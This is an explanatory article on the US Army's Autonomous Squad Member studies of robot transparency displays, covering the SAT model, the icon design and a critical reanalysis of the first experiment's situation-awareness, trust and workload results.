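# Autonomous Squad Member studies of robot transparency displays for dismounted soldiers

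## The robot squad member and the idea of a transparent agent

The Autonomous Squad Member (ASM) was a small ground robot that accompanied an infantry squad and carried its supplies. It existed only in simulation in the studies of its display. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida designed a screen whose icons showed what the robot was doing, why, and what its software predicted would follow. They compared versions of the screen in three experiments published between 2015 and 2020. They were studying agent transparency, which is how well an interface lets a person understand the intent, performance, plans and reasoning of an intelligent agent. An intelligent agent is a system that observes its surroundings and adjusts its actions to reach a goal.

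*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) begins with an imagined patrol. A squad is on a routine reconnaissance mission in woodland when a small display on one soldier's body armor starts to flash. He reads on the robot's display that mortar fire has recently hit the path ahead and that a rock ledge shelters another path. He knows that troops may be nearby, so he motions the squad onto the sheltered path, and the mission ends safely.

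The scene is fictional, but a real display would have to meet the conditions it describes. The soldier is moving, has time for little more than a glance, and makes the decision himself. He also has to believe what the display shows. A soldier who had already received several false warnings that morning might well have stayed on the original path.

### Why a soldier needs to know, and how trust fails

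A dismounted soldier is a soldier on foot. Boyce and colleagues write that these soldiers often face situations that call for quick and effective action. If a robot in the squad follows its own plan, they must keep track of it as well. A robot that leaves the agreed path may have detected a danger, in which case the squad should follow it, or it may have broken down, in which case the squad should stop it. In military systems the person usually keeps the final authority over the machine, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review that covers the ASM and two related projects. But someone who cannot tell what the machine is doing can hardly use that authority well. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) cite earlier studies in which operators doubted an agent's actions because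 they could not understand its state or its reasons.

Whether a soldier acts on the robot's information depends on trust. Boyce and colleagues use a definition from a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See, who describe trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent to help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Too much trust leads to what Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called misuse in 1997, in which the operator grows complacent and stops checking. The operator may then miss a problem because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission), or follow the machine even though other signs show it is wrong (an error of commission). Too little trust leads to disuse, in which the operator rejects sound help. Frequent false alarms are the most likely cause of disuse.

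Chen and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by whether the machine was right and what the operator did about it.

| The machine's decision | What the operator does | Outcome | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use | Calibrated |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse | Distrust |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | Overtrust |
| Wrong | Overrides it and makes the right correction | Proper disuse | Calibrated |
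| Wrong | Overrides it and makes a wrong correction | Error | Error |

On the patrol, misuse could mean following the robot onto a path under fire, and disuse could mean walking into shelling that the robot had detected. In the bottom row, the soldier is right to suspect the robot but still chooses badly. This has less to do with trust, and a display could help him only by also showing something about the alternatives.

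Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. Military research has found both too much trust and too little. The 2018 review describes work with RoboLeader, a software agent that managed a team of robots for one operator. When RoboLeader was highly autonomous, people became complacent and relied too heavily on its recommendations. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* describes crews who often reached qualifying scores in live-fire gunnery with robotic vehicles, yet reported low to moderate trust and did many tasks by hand, even after substantial training. These soldiers were vehicle crews, not dismounted soldiers, and their caution counts as disuse only if the machines would have done the work well. Still, the finding suggests that training and good scores are not enough to make soldiers hand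 work over to a robot.

### Situation awareness and the SAT model

Chen and colleagues worked out what a display should contain by starting from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness (SA), which describes what people know about a changing environment. Endsley divides SA into three levels. Suppose the ASM is heading for a rally point, where the squad will regroup, and turns off the direct path to avoid a stretch that mortars have hit. At Level 1, perception, the soldier notices craters ahead and sees the robot turn left. At Level 2, comprehension, he understands from this that the direct path is dangerous and that the robot is going around it. At Level 3, projection, he predicts that the robot will still reach the rally point, but late.

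Endsley's levels describe knowledge in the person's head. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, describes the information that an agent's interface has to supply so that a person can have such knowledge about the agent. It too has three levels, and the same detour can illustrate them:

- SAT Level 1 is what the agent is doing and aims to do: its current state, its goals and its proposed actions. The display would show the rally point as the goal and the left-hand path as the plan.
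- SAT Level 2 is why. It covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints and opportunities that entered into it. Here the display would show shelling on the direct path and cover on the other, and would indicate that avoiding damage had outweighed saving time.
- SAT Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen, including its uncertainty. The display might show an arrival ten minutes behind schedule with less battery left, and mark the ground below the ledge as possibly impassable.

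Besides Endsley's theory, Chen and colleagues drew on a framework for building software agents around beliefs, desires and intentions, and on Lee's proposal that an operator should be able to see a system's purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the system is for, process is how its algorithm works and whether that suits the task, and performance is how reliable and capable it is. For instance, an operator who understands an unmanned vehicle's performance knows that it tends to fail on a certain kind of terrain. Lee added that the display should simplify this information to avoid overwhelming the operator, which matters a good deal for someone on foot.

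The SAT levels resemble the levels in Endsley's theory but fit together differently. In Endsley's theory, a person builds comprehension on perception and projection on comprehension. The SAT levels are separate kinds of information, and a designer can show one without another. For example, a soldier could see the robot's prediction that it will arrive late without seeing what made it turn. Whether he would be worse off for that is an empirical question, and the answer directly affects how crowded the screen has to be.

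The original model also describes communication in only one direction, from the agent to the person. By 2018 the Army researchers had proposed an extended version in which the person also conveys goals and reasoning to the agent, so that each can correct the other. The ASM display had been only a small step toward this, showing the robot's interpretation of what its human teammates were doing.

### Two claims that came before the data

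The 2014 report set out the model before the team had any results from the ASM, and two of its claims are specific enough to check against the later experiments.

Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. A person who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less, so a display that lowers trust in such a system is working as intended. They predict that trust will match reliability, with low trust in an unreliable system, moderate trust in a somewhat reliable one and high trust in a perfectly reliable one. People should then make better decisions about when to use the system.

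A year later Boyce and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2014 report, proposed a simpler hypothesis for the first experiment, that more transparency would raise trust. A few pages earlier, they had listed Lee and See's recommendations, including that appropriate trust matters more than high trust. The two positions agree if the robot is reliable, because a well-informed person then has good reason to trust it more, but they diverge when the robot makes mistakes. A higher score on a trust questionnaire is weak evidence of calibration unless the experimenters also know how much trust the robot deserved. The clearest way to find out is to have the robot err some of the time and see whether trust falls.

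The 2018 review adds that an agent that reveals when it is uncertain may gain trust even though it is less reliable, because people come to rely on it to flag its own limits. In the detour example, a soldier might trust the robot's warning that the ground is doubtful a great deal but its choice of path very little, and a single trust score would not separate these two kinds of trust.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that, because the SAT levels are independent, an operator who is short of time may need only Levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and the projected outcome, to make a good enough decision. They offer this in one sentence as an illustration and cite no experiment for it. The idea is still reasonable, because a soldier with two seconds to spare mainly has to decide whether to go along with the detour, and "left, ten minutes late" may be enough information for that.

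Their views on workload lend it some support. They expect workload to grow as a display shows more, since the operator has more to read and process, but they think Level 3 can offset part of the increase by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do mentally. They don't claim any such offset for Level 2.

But leaving out the reasons can hide flaws in the agent's plan. The 2018 review describes an agent that plans around three constraints when its human partner knows, perhaps from an intelligence report, that one of them no longer matters. If the agent does not show its reasons, the person cannot tell that the plan could be better. On the patrol, the soldier might have heard over the radio that the mortar was out of action. A display limited to Levels 1 and 3 would show him the detour and the delay, but not that the robot was avoiding a danger that had passed. Dropping Level 2 therefore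 looks safest when the robot's information is at least as recent as the soldier's.

The first two ASM experiments could not show what effect projections have without reasons, because the researchers added the levels cumulatively. Every display with projections (Level 3) also gave reasons (Level 2), so no participant worked with Levels 1 and 3 alone.

### The project and its sponsors

The ASM project began under the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, a US Defense Department program. When the department announced its selections, Cronk (2013) reported in *Cost-saving Pilot Programs to Support Warfighter Autonomy* that officials had chosen seven projects from more than 50 submissions and expected to spend about $45 million on them over three years. A spokeswoman said that none of the seven involved research on autonomous weapons. McNally (2016) wrote in *Autonomy researchers discuss future recommendations*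 that the initiative sought ideas from the department's own laboratory scientists and encouraged them to work across the services.

The Army Research Laboratory and the Naval Research Laboratory were partners in the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM) project, which aimed to give a ground robot perception, reasoning and an understanding of what it perceived. The transparency display was one part of the project. In 2014, Chen and colleagues described the robot's role in reconnaissance on foot, emphasizing the moment when a firefight breaks out and the robot suddenly has to assess the situation. The 2018 review describes the robot as a "robotic mule" that carries supplies to a rally point and decides along the way whether to continue, go around an obstacle or seek cover.

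Jessie Chen, a research psychologist at the Army laboratory, was a central figure in the display work, and several of her co-authors came from the University of Central Florida's Institute for Simulation and Training in Orlando. Boyce and colleagues reported the first experiment in May 2015, and Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues reported the second in papers of 2016 and 2017. In *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (January 2018), the Army laboratory described the ASM project as recently completed, but Julia Wright and colleagues published one more experiment online in 2019 and in print in 2020.

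### What the workload and usability questionnaires measure

Besides trust, the researchers studied whether a fuller display added to its user's workload, the mental effort that a task demands. They measured workload mostly with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, a person rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well he or she performed. These subjective ratings can show that someone felt hurried or overloaded, but they depend on the task as well as the display. A low score from a person sitting at a desk is therefore weak evidence that using the same display on a march would take little effort.

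Boyce and colleagues also used the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire by John Brooke that yields a score from 0 to 100. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as that the system was easy to use, that it was needlessly complex, or that they would need a technical person's support to use it. Boyce and colleagues wanted to check that differences between groups came from the information on the screen and not from dislike of the interface. But they also predicted that more transparency would make people like the interface better, and that result would make the check fail.

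The researchers tested whether participants understood the display by using SA probes, which are questions about the robot and its surroundings asked during the task. The two questionnaires don't measure this understanding, because someone may find a screen pleasant and undemanding and still misunderstand why the robot turned left.

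## How the display shows the robot's goals, reasons and predictions

The icons on the ASM display represent decisions that the robot's software would have to make. The project based that software on goal-driven autonomy, an approach in which a program can change its goal as well as its plan. If a road is closed, an ordinary planning program looks for another route to the destination it was given, whereas a goal-driven program might choose a different destination. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) reported in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* that ARTUE, an early agent of this kind, performed well in a complex simulated environment and needed all of its components.

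### From an unexpected event to a new goal

A goal-driven program makes predictions along with its plans. On the patrol, it might predict that in two minutes the robot will reach the next waypoint with the squad walking beside it. The program compares this prediction with what the sensors detect. If the soldiers have dropped to the ground instead, the program searches for an event that would explain the mismatch, such as incoming fire. It then reconsiders the robot's goal, which could be to head for cover or to keep going and deliver the supplies on time.

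The program chooses between such goals by weighing motivators, which are considerations for or against each goal. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* gives two examples for the ASM: accomplishing the mission and staying able to achieve future goals. The motivators' priority depends on the surroundings, the results of the robot's past actions, its remaining resources and the state of its human teammates. The program then selects an action and predicts what resources that action will use.

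M-ARTUE, a later version of ARTUE, had an explicit formula for the weighing. It gave each possible goal *g* a score, added up over all motivators *m*:

score(*g*) = Σ urgency(*m*) × fitness(*m*, *g*)

Urgency is how pressing a motivator is at the moment, and fitness is how well the plan for a goal would satisfy that motivator. A plan's score is the sum of urgency times fitness across the motivators. For example, saving time might have an urgency of 0.8 and avoiding damage an urgency of 0.3. Staying on the direct path has a fitness of 0.9 for saving time and 0.2 for avoiding damage, so it scores 0.78. A detour has a fitness of 0.4 for saving time and 0.9 for avoiding damage, so it scores 0.59, and the robot stays on the direct path. If a wheel starts to fail and the urgency of avoiding damage rises to 0.9, the direct path scores 0.90 and the detour 1.13, so the robot takes the detour.

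In this example, avoiding damage contributes most to the winning score, so the display would show its icon as the top motivator. The soldier could not tell from that icon how close the direct path came to being chosen. The example's numbers are invented, M-ARTUE had different motivators, and the ASM's software may not have used the same arithmetic.

### What the Navy prototype could do

Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues (2015), in *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe a prototype of the robot's reasoning software. Two of them worked at the Naval Research Laboratory and three at Knexus Research, a company in Virginia. The prototype had five components that ran in a repeating cycle:

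1. A language interpreter turns overheard speech into facts. Its grammar covers only talk about missions, which is workable because soldiers use many standard phrases. From "Man down" it derives that someone on the robot's team is injured.
2. An explanation generator combines these facts with other observations and looks for a sequence of actions and events that would account for them.
3. A plan recognizer compares the soldiers' inferred actions with a library of known plans and takes the closest match as their current plan and goal.
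4. A goal selector chooses the robot's own goal in light of what the squad is trying to do.
5. A plan generator works out the actions that will reach that goal.

Gillespie and colleagues demonstrated the system on a scripted reconnaissance mission in which a sniper attacks the squad. The software had already inferred that an unknown person had fired toward one soldier's position when another soldier called "Man down." It produced two possible explanations for the call, that someone had just been hit or that someone had been injured earlier and the speaker was only now commenting on it. Two of the soldiers had changed their goals by this time, but the plan recognizer did not detect the change immediately. It correctly identified both as responding to a sniper only after further observations, including a soldier taking up a defensive position at a tree.

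The prototype could recognize that the squad had changed its goal, but it could not yet change the robot's goal. Gillespie and colleagues write that their goal selector used one fixed goal and that they had yet to build most of this component. They also had not yet measured how accurately the system interpreted speech or recognized plans. The 2018 review cites their paper when describing how the ASM ranks competing motivators, but the 2015 prototype did not rank them.

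### Scripted behavior in the experiments

This software did not steer the robot in the first experiment. Boyce and colleagues showed the robot as a small vehicle icon that moved along a predefined path. Their report covers work up to February 2015. Three months later, the Navy prototype still had its fixed goal.

The evidence is less direct for the later experiments. In *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) review the displays from all three experiments. In explaining the redesign before the second experiment, they refer to the agent architecture as simulated. In the third experiment, the researchers compared a reliable robot with one that occasionally misread the squad's behavior, so they must have controlled when it made mistakes.

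Participants most likely watched events and explanations that the researchers had prepared. This is a sensible way to compare displays because everyone can see the same robot do the same things. It also lets experimenters match the motivator on the screen to the robot's behavior. On a working robot, the software would have to identify the decisive reason itself, and a clear icon could show the wrong one. The experiments tested how well people read the display when researchers controlled its content, and they provide little evidence about whether goal-driven software could supply that content.

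### The map and its colored hazard zones

In their 2014 design concept, Chen and colleagues placed icons on a Google Earth view of the possible routes. Some icons marked a need for information. A blue cell tower, for example, showed where the robot needed to know more about signal strength. Others marked hazards, such as rough ground on which the robot might overheat. A third group marked affordances, meaning conditions that would help the robot. A green eye meant that nothing restricted its line of sight.

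The display in the first experiment still used icons on a map but added panels of status information. For SAT Level 1, Cha and colleagues describe a current status module that covered the robot's condition, including its sensors and fuel. Each entry had a green background if its status was good, yellow if medium and red if poor.

For Level 2, the map used icons to show conditions around the robot: enemy or supporting fire, rough or easy terrain, and jammed or extended communications. A ring around each icon marked the area affected. The ring was red if conditions there would hamper the robot's resources and green if they would not. Small shapes along the ring showed which condition it represented.

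For Level 3, a projected status module at the top right showed expected resource losses in the same three colors, with green for no loss, yellow for a possible loss of some resources and red for a loss of many. If the robot was uncertain, the background of the entry or the ring on the map became semi-opaque.

The rings showed which conditions the robot had considered, but not which one had decided its route. If the map showed both enemy fire and rough terrain, a soldier would have to work out which one the robot was avoiding. He would then have to look from the map to a separate panel to see the detour's expected drawbacks. This is more awkward on patrol than at a desk.

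### The transparency module

For the second experiment, the researchers redesigned the display around an "at a glance" transparency module in the upper left corner. Its icons show the robot's plan, its top motivator and the predicted outcome. Cha and colleagues describe these as the how, the why and the immediate future.

The ASM's designers contrast this display with the one in IMPACT, a related project in which an operator had two minutes to compare two plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. IMPACT's screen could include maps, comparison charts and written explanations. The ASM's designers reduced the scene to a simple story in pictures because an infantry squad is busy and might be attacked at any moment. They also did so because their participants were university students who had never used the system, although the wider project had drawn on advice from active-duty personnel.

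The 2018 review includes an annotated picture of the new display. Its description of the versions in the second experiment refers to eight numbered items:

| Item | What it shows | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's current goal or plan, in the transparency module | 1 |
| 2 | The top motivator, such as time or a resource | 2 |
| 3 | The predicted outcome | 3 |
| 4 | The robot's interpretation of what its teammates are doing | 1 |
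| 8 | Current resource levels | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | What the robot has detected around it, as diamond and triangular icons | 1 |
| 9 and 10, auras | Uncertainty about that information | 3 |
| 12 | The robot's location | 1 |

The entries for items 1 and 12 are partly interpretation. The review uses the number 12 for both the location and the current goal, and it lists item 1 under Level 1 but describes it as the highest influence on the robot's reasoning. Cha and colleagues state that the simplest version of the module showed the current goal, so item 1 is most likely the goal icon.

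Small red squares beside the outcome icon show how much of a resource the robot predicts it will use or lose. A solid square means a certain loss, and a faint square means a possible one. For example, one solid and one faint square beside a battery mean that the robot will lose one level of energy and may lose a second. The Level 3 versions also show the projected time to the destination.

The motivator icon shows the soldier which consideration prevailed, which the soldier would have to work out from the rings. Cha and colleagues note that the icon does not show the purpose or weight of the competing goals, so a user cannot see how the robot set its priorities. They suggest letting users call up the underlying logic. This would keep the main screen simple, but a soldier on the move would need a free hand and more time to use it.

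In the third experiment, the display showed more of this logic automatically. A second row of icons below the module showed the basis for the goal, the motivator and the prediction. This could be something the robot had detected, such as a loud noise or the squad lying down, or an internal factor, such as the need to save energy.

### The robot's view of its human teammates

The squad-state icon (item 4) is unusual because a soldier can check it without knowing anything about the software. He can see whether his squad is walking or taking cover, whereas a forecast of battery use is hard for him to verify. If the icon doesn't match what he sees, he has reason to doubt whatever the robot does next.

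In the sniper demonstration, for a time the prototype still identified two soldiers as investigating a route after they had turned to deal with the sniper. A squad-state icon driven by that software would have been out of date. A soldier who noticed this could have expected the robot to carry on as before.

A soldier could use the icon to discover a misunderstanding but could not correct it through the display. According to the 2018 review, the researchers planned to add controls to the transparency module so that a person could, for instance, change the priority of a constraint.

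### Design principles behind the icons

Ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed for complex control systems, was the main influence on both displays. In this approach, the designer represents an abstract property by something people can see directly, such as the thickness of a line or the size of an icon. With the hazard rings, for example, a soldier can see whether the robot's path crosses a ring without comparing coordinates.

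Boyce and colleagues also drew on Rasmussen's account of how people interpret displays, in which they perceive some features directly, understand others by convention and have to reason about the rest. On the ASM display, people perceive the extent of a ring directly and understand by convention that a red background means poor status. They probably have to reason about the motivator icon, at least at first, because a picture associated with time could mean that the robot is late, that it is waiting or that it chose this path to save time.

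An integrated display puts related information in one place so that the user does not have to collect it. The transparency module does this for the plan, the reason and the outcome, and the red squares combine the size of a loss with its certainty. An icon by de Visser and colleagues, with five levels of evidence about trust and risk, carried integration much further. Chen and colleagues worried that users would have trouble remembering all its combinations and that two nearly identical versions could have different meanings.

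Pre-attentive cues are visual features, such as hue, size and number, that people register before they deliberately attend to an object. The colored backgrounds in the status modules use hue. The red squares use number, so a soldier should be able to tell one square from two without counting.

Pictograms are simple drawings that stand for an action or a message. Chen and colleagues cite research by Dowse and colleagues on pictures used to explain the side effects of HIV drugs to people with limited literacy. The successful pictures were simple, had a clear focus and reflected familiar experiences. The battery symbol on the ASM display easily meets these conditions. Motivators are harder to draw because few familiar objects convey that one consideration outweighed the others.

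The displays only partly follow the team's own guidance on uncertainty. Chen and colleagues recommend graphics because people find numerical probabilities confusing, and the faint squares fit that advice. Their 2014 list associates greater opacity with greater uncertainty, but both displays used fainter marks for uncertain information, which seems more natural. Chen and colleagues also recommend presenting military outcomes in terms of success, because people often take risks to avoid a certain loss, but the red squares show losses. A soldier deciding whether to stop the robot might react differently if the squares showed the energy it would have left.

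### How far the researchers tested the icons

The 2018 review calls the icons in the transparency module "user-tested" and cites the 2016 paper by Selkowitz and colleagues. The review gives no numbers with this claim, such as how many people saw each icon or what share of them understood it.

Two other publications report test results, but neither shows whether people understood the icons. The abstract of *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2017) reports that in user testing of the ASM and IMPACT interfaces, operator performance and trust calibration improved as transparency increased. That result concerns adding information to the interface as a whole. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) found no difference in perceived usability between versions of the display, which suggests that the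 extra icons did not make the screen noticeably more annoying to use.

The gap complicates the comparison of SAT levels. If participants do not benefit from the motivator icon, they may have no use for the robot's reason, or they may not have understood the icon. A separate recognition test reporting the share of correct answers for each icon would help distinguish these explanations.

### An obstacle on the path

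Suppose a fallen tree blocks the robot's way to the rally point. Climbing over it would be faster but might damage the robot, so the software chooses a detour. The table shows what the main parts of the display could contain in this invented case.

| Part of the display | Before the tree | During the detour | Back on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Move forward | Go around the obstacle | Move forward |
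| Top motivator | Time | Avoiding damage | Time |
| Predicted outcome | On time, one solid square beside the battery | Late, one solid and one faint square | Late, one solid square |
| Squad's state | Walking | Climbing over the tree | Walking |
| Battery level | Full | Full | One level lower |
| Surroundings | Clear path | Obstacle, with an aura if its extent is uncertain | Obstacle behind the robot |

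A soldier who looks at the module during the detour can see that the robot is going around the tree to avoid damage and may use two levels of energy. When the robot returns to the path, its battery has dropped by one level, and the faint square is gone because the possible second loss did not occur.

Cha and colleagues describe a case from the third experiment in which the soldiers get down to crawl under an obstacle and the robot mistakes this for a reaction to incoming fire. It starts evasive action when it should go around the obstacle. On the display, the plan icon would change to evasion and the squad-state icon would show soldiers under fire. A soldier who saw only the plan and its predicted outcome might suspect a real attack that he had missed. The squad-state icon would reveal the robot's mistake, but he would have to notice it while crawling under the obstacle.

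## A first experiment on adding reasons and projections to a status display

In the first ASM experiment, Boyce and colleagues tested whether people would understand the robot better and trust it more as its display covered more SAT levels. Forty-eight college students signed up, but three left incomplete data, which the researchers set aside as pilot data. The analysis covers the remaining 45, whose mean age was 21.

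The researchers randomly assigned 15 students to each of three displays:

- Group 1 saw only the current-status icons, which covered perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications.
- Group 2 also saw the red and green zones on the map.
- Group 3 also saw the fainter marking of uncertain zones and the projected-status icons, which described the end of the scenario.

The experiment used the zones to represent SAT Level 2, the robot's reasons. But the robot followed a fixed path and had no route choices to explain, so Group 2 received something closer to a hazard map than an explanation. Cha and colleagues later described the small shapes around each zone as a key to the type of condition, but Boyce and colleagues write that the shapes had no specific meaning and that only the color mattered.

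### Two hours at a desk

Boyce and colleagues describe the participant's role as that of a dismounted soldier who keeps the rest of the squad informed about the robot. In practice, the students watched and answered questions, and could not steer the robot or change its plan. After about 45 minutes of training, they went through six scenarios of ten waypoints each, always in the same order. Each scenario paused at intervals for SA probes, which the students had to answer from memory. The session took about two hours, including questionnaires, and a researcher watched each participant through a camera in case they fell asleep.

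The students had nothing else to look at, unlike a soldier on patrol, so an extra row of icons added little to their workload. Difficulty with the fuller display would therefore be more informative than success, because a display that is hard to use at a desk is probably at least as hard to use on a march.

### Probes that only some displays could answer

Each of the eight SA probes appeared three times per scenario, so every participant answered each probe 18 times. The score is the share of the correct options that the participant picked, averaged over those 18 answers.

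| SA probe | Group 1 (status) | Group 2 (and zones) | Group 3 (and projections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 0.924 | 0.859 | 0.867 |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 0.793 | 0.869 | 0.763 |
| Which resource does the robot need to be least concerned about? | 0.817 | 0.783 | 0.768 |
| How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 0.633 | 0.728 | 0.682 |
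| When did your current status last change? | 0.595 | 0.627 | 0.643 |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 0.608 | 0.884 | 0.891 |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 0.371 | 0.790 | 0.806 |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 0.308 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

The differences are by far the largest on the last three probes, which concern the zones. Group 1 never saw the zones, so its correct answer to these probes was "I don't know". After a first look at the results, Boyce and colleagues decided this was unfair to group 1 and removed the three probes from the comparison of all groups. They used all eight probes to compare groups 2 and 3.

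Removing them was the right decision, and the correlations in the report's appendix help explain why. In group 2, students who did well at naming the green resources also tended to do well at naming the last hazard (a correlation of 0.894). In group 1 the correlation was negative (−0.576), so students who read the status icons better tended to do worse on the hazard probe. They may have tried to work out an answer instead of admitting they could not know. For group 1, the probe seems to have measured willingness to say "I don't know" rather than awareness of the robot.

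The problem extends beyond the three unfair questions. A higher score on a probe about something that only the fuller display shows means little more than that people can read the display. If every display shows the information, the added elements can hardly help and may distract. Boyce and colleagues remark that including the three probes would have made the differences between groups even larger. That is true, but only because two of the screens showed the answers and the third did not.

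Testing whether people can read a display has some merit, since a display exists to deliver information. After a short training session, group 2 scored 0.884 at counting the visible hazards, so the zones were at least legible. But a legible element can still be useless to a soldier, and the experiment was meant to find out whether the extra information improved people's understanding of the robot.

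A better probe would be about an event that no display states outright, such as whether the robot will reach the rally point with enough battery left to return. Group 1 could estimate this from the current battery level, group 2 could also allow for rough ground ahead, and group 3 could compare its own estimate with the robot's. The researchers could then check the answers against what happened in the simulation. None of the eight probes required a prediction about the robot. The closest was the probe about the resource of least concern. Group 3 scored lowest on it, although the gap was small compared with the spread within each group. The same objection applies to any transparency study in which the researchers write the probes from the contents of the fullest display.

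### A significant test with no clear winner

Five probes remained that every group could answer. Boyce and colleagues dropped the one about the number of stops because its scores varied much more in some groups than in others, which violated an assumption of their statistical test. On the other four, the mean scores were 0.782 for group 1, 0.784 for group 2 and 0.760 for group 3.

The researchers then ran a multivariate analysis of variance, which tests whether any weighted combination of the four scores separates the groups. It gave p = 0.014, meaning that differences at least this large would arise in about 14 of 1,000 experiments if the displays had no effect. But no difference was significant when they compared the groups in pairs on each probe and corrected for the number of comparisons.

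The two results are compatible because the groups' scores differed in pattern but hardly at all in overall level. Group 1 did best at naming the green resources, group 2 at naming the ones that had last dropped, and group 3 at recalling when the status had last changed. The multivariate test can detect any such pattern, whether or not the fuller displays helped. Boyce and colleagues count the multivariate result as partial support for their hypothesis that SA rises with each added level of information. The means do not support this hypothesis, since the group with the most information had the lowest mean.

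They also report an effect size of 0.37, which would normally mean that the display accounted for 37 percent of the variation in scores. The figure is one minus Wilks' lambda, the statistic behind the test, which was 0.623. With three groups, the differences can run along two independent dimensions, and lambda multiplies together the shares of variation that the display leaves unexplained on each:

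Λ = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the shares that the display explains. If each is 0.21, Λ is 0.79 × 0.79, or about 0.62, and one minus Λ is about 0.38, although the display explains only 21 percent on either dimension. The usual correction is to take the square root of Λ first, which gives 1 − √0.623 = 0.21. That figure still tends to be too high, because the test picks the combination of scores that best separates this particular sample. In an experiment of this size, the corrected figure would average about 0.09 even if the displays made no difference.

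The test comparing only groups 2 and 3 found no significant difference (p = 0.978). It covered six of the eight probes because Boyce and colleagues had again removed the two that violated its assumptions. One of the removed probes, about the resources last reduced, had the largest gap between the two groups, 0.869 against 0.763. A two-sample test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.005 for that gap. This is only a lead for another experiment, because the largest of eight differences could be due to chance, and the researchers' own corrected comparisons had found no significant differences.

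If the gap is real, adding projections made students worse at recalling which resource had just dropped. These students saw two sets of resource icons and may have mixed up the current and projected ones, which looked much alike. But group 3 named the currently green resources as accurately as group 2, and a simple mix-up should have lowered group 3's accuracy there too.

### Trust rose in group 2 only

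Boyce and colleagues gave participants two trust questionnaires both before and after the scenarios. One had 11 items, each rated from 1 to 7, for a maximum total of 77. On the other, participants estimated the percentage of time the robot would behave in various ways, such as functioning successfully or following directions.

| Questionnaire | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-item scale, before | 54.60 | 57.20 | 61.47 |
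| 11-item scale, after | 52.67 | 60.67 | 60.07 |
| Change | −1.93 | +3.47 | −1.40 |
| Percentage scale, before | 65.64 | 75.26 | 73.79 |
| Percentage scale, after | 65.31 | 79.02 | 73.02 |
| Change | −0.33 | +3.76 | −0.77 |

On the 11-item scale, the changes differed between groups at p = 0.045, just under the 0.05 threshold, but no pairwise comparison was significant after correction. Before anyone had watched the robot, group 3 scored almost seven points above group 1, about twice the largest change that followed. Groups 2 and 3 finished within a point of each other, so their changes in trust differed largely because group 3 had started higher. People who score unusually high on a questionnaire also tend to score somewhat lower the next time. Group 1 started lowest and still fell, which that tendency can't explain.

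The questionnaire also did not match the hypothesis. Its items were about automation in general, such as whether the respondent was wary of automation or found automated systems dependable. A student could easily come to trust the ASM without thinking better of automation as a whole, or the reverse. The percentage scale was more relevant because it was about the robot itself. On that scale, the changes did not differ significantly (p = 0.677), although group 2 was again the only group whose score rose.

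After the scenarios, group 2 scored 79 and group 1 scored 65. These scores don't show that the display caused a large gain, because group 2 was already almost ten points ahead when its members had seen only a picture of the robot. Chance can easily produce a gap of that size in groups of 15.

A third questionnaire measured trust in four stages of the system's work: gathering information, integrating it, making decisions and carrying them out. Group 1 had the lowest average trust at every stage. Group 2 had the highest at the first three, and groups 2 and 3 were nearly equal for carrying out actions. Boyce and colleagues treat these results as partial support for the hypothesis that transparency raises trust, but they report no significance test for them. Because this questionnaire was given only at the end of the experiment, it also can't show how much of the gap existed from the start. None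 of the three questionnaires can show whether trust was well calibrated, because the researchers did not vary the robot's reliability.

### Workload and usability

Boyce and colleagues expected workload to rise with each added level. Average NASA-TLX scores, out of 100, were 38.1 for group 1, 37.2 for group 2 and 41.4 for group 3. Participants also rated their workload from 1 to 5 once during each of the six scenarios, and those ratings did not differ between groups in any scenario.

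These figures do not rule out an increase in workload large enough for a soldier to notice. Scores varied widely from person to person, with standard deviations of 16 to 18 points, and each group had only 15 members. A conventional 95 percent interval for the difference between groups 2 and 3 runs from about 8 points lower with projections to about 17 points higher. In addition, the NASA-TLX analysis that Boyce and colleagues report examines whether the groups had different profiles across the six subscales, which is not quite the same as whether one group found the task harder overall.

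On the System Usability Scale, group 1 gave its display 66.5 out of 100, group 2 gave 78.4 and group 3 gave 70.4. The researchers had predicted a steady rise from group 1 to group 3, but group 2's display scored highest, as it did on most of the trust measures. The differences in usability were not significant (p = 0.096). The students in group 2 may have trusted their display because it showed them what they needed. They may equally have found it pleasant to use and let that influence their answers about trust, a possibility the usability scale was meant to rule out.

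### Group 3's return to the status icons

At the end, participants named the parts of the interface that they had used or found useful. They could name more than one.

| Part of the display | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-status icons | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| Zones | not shown | 11 | 3 |
| Marking of uncertain zones | not shown | not shown | 0 |
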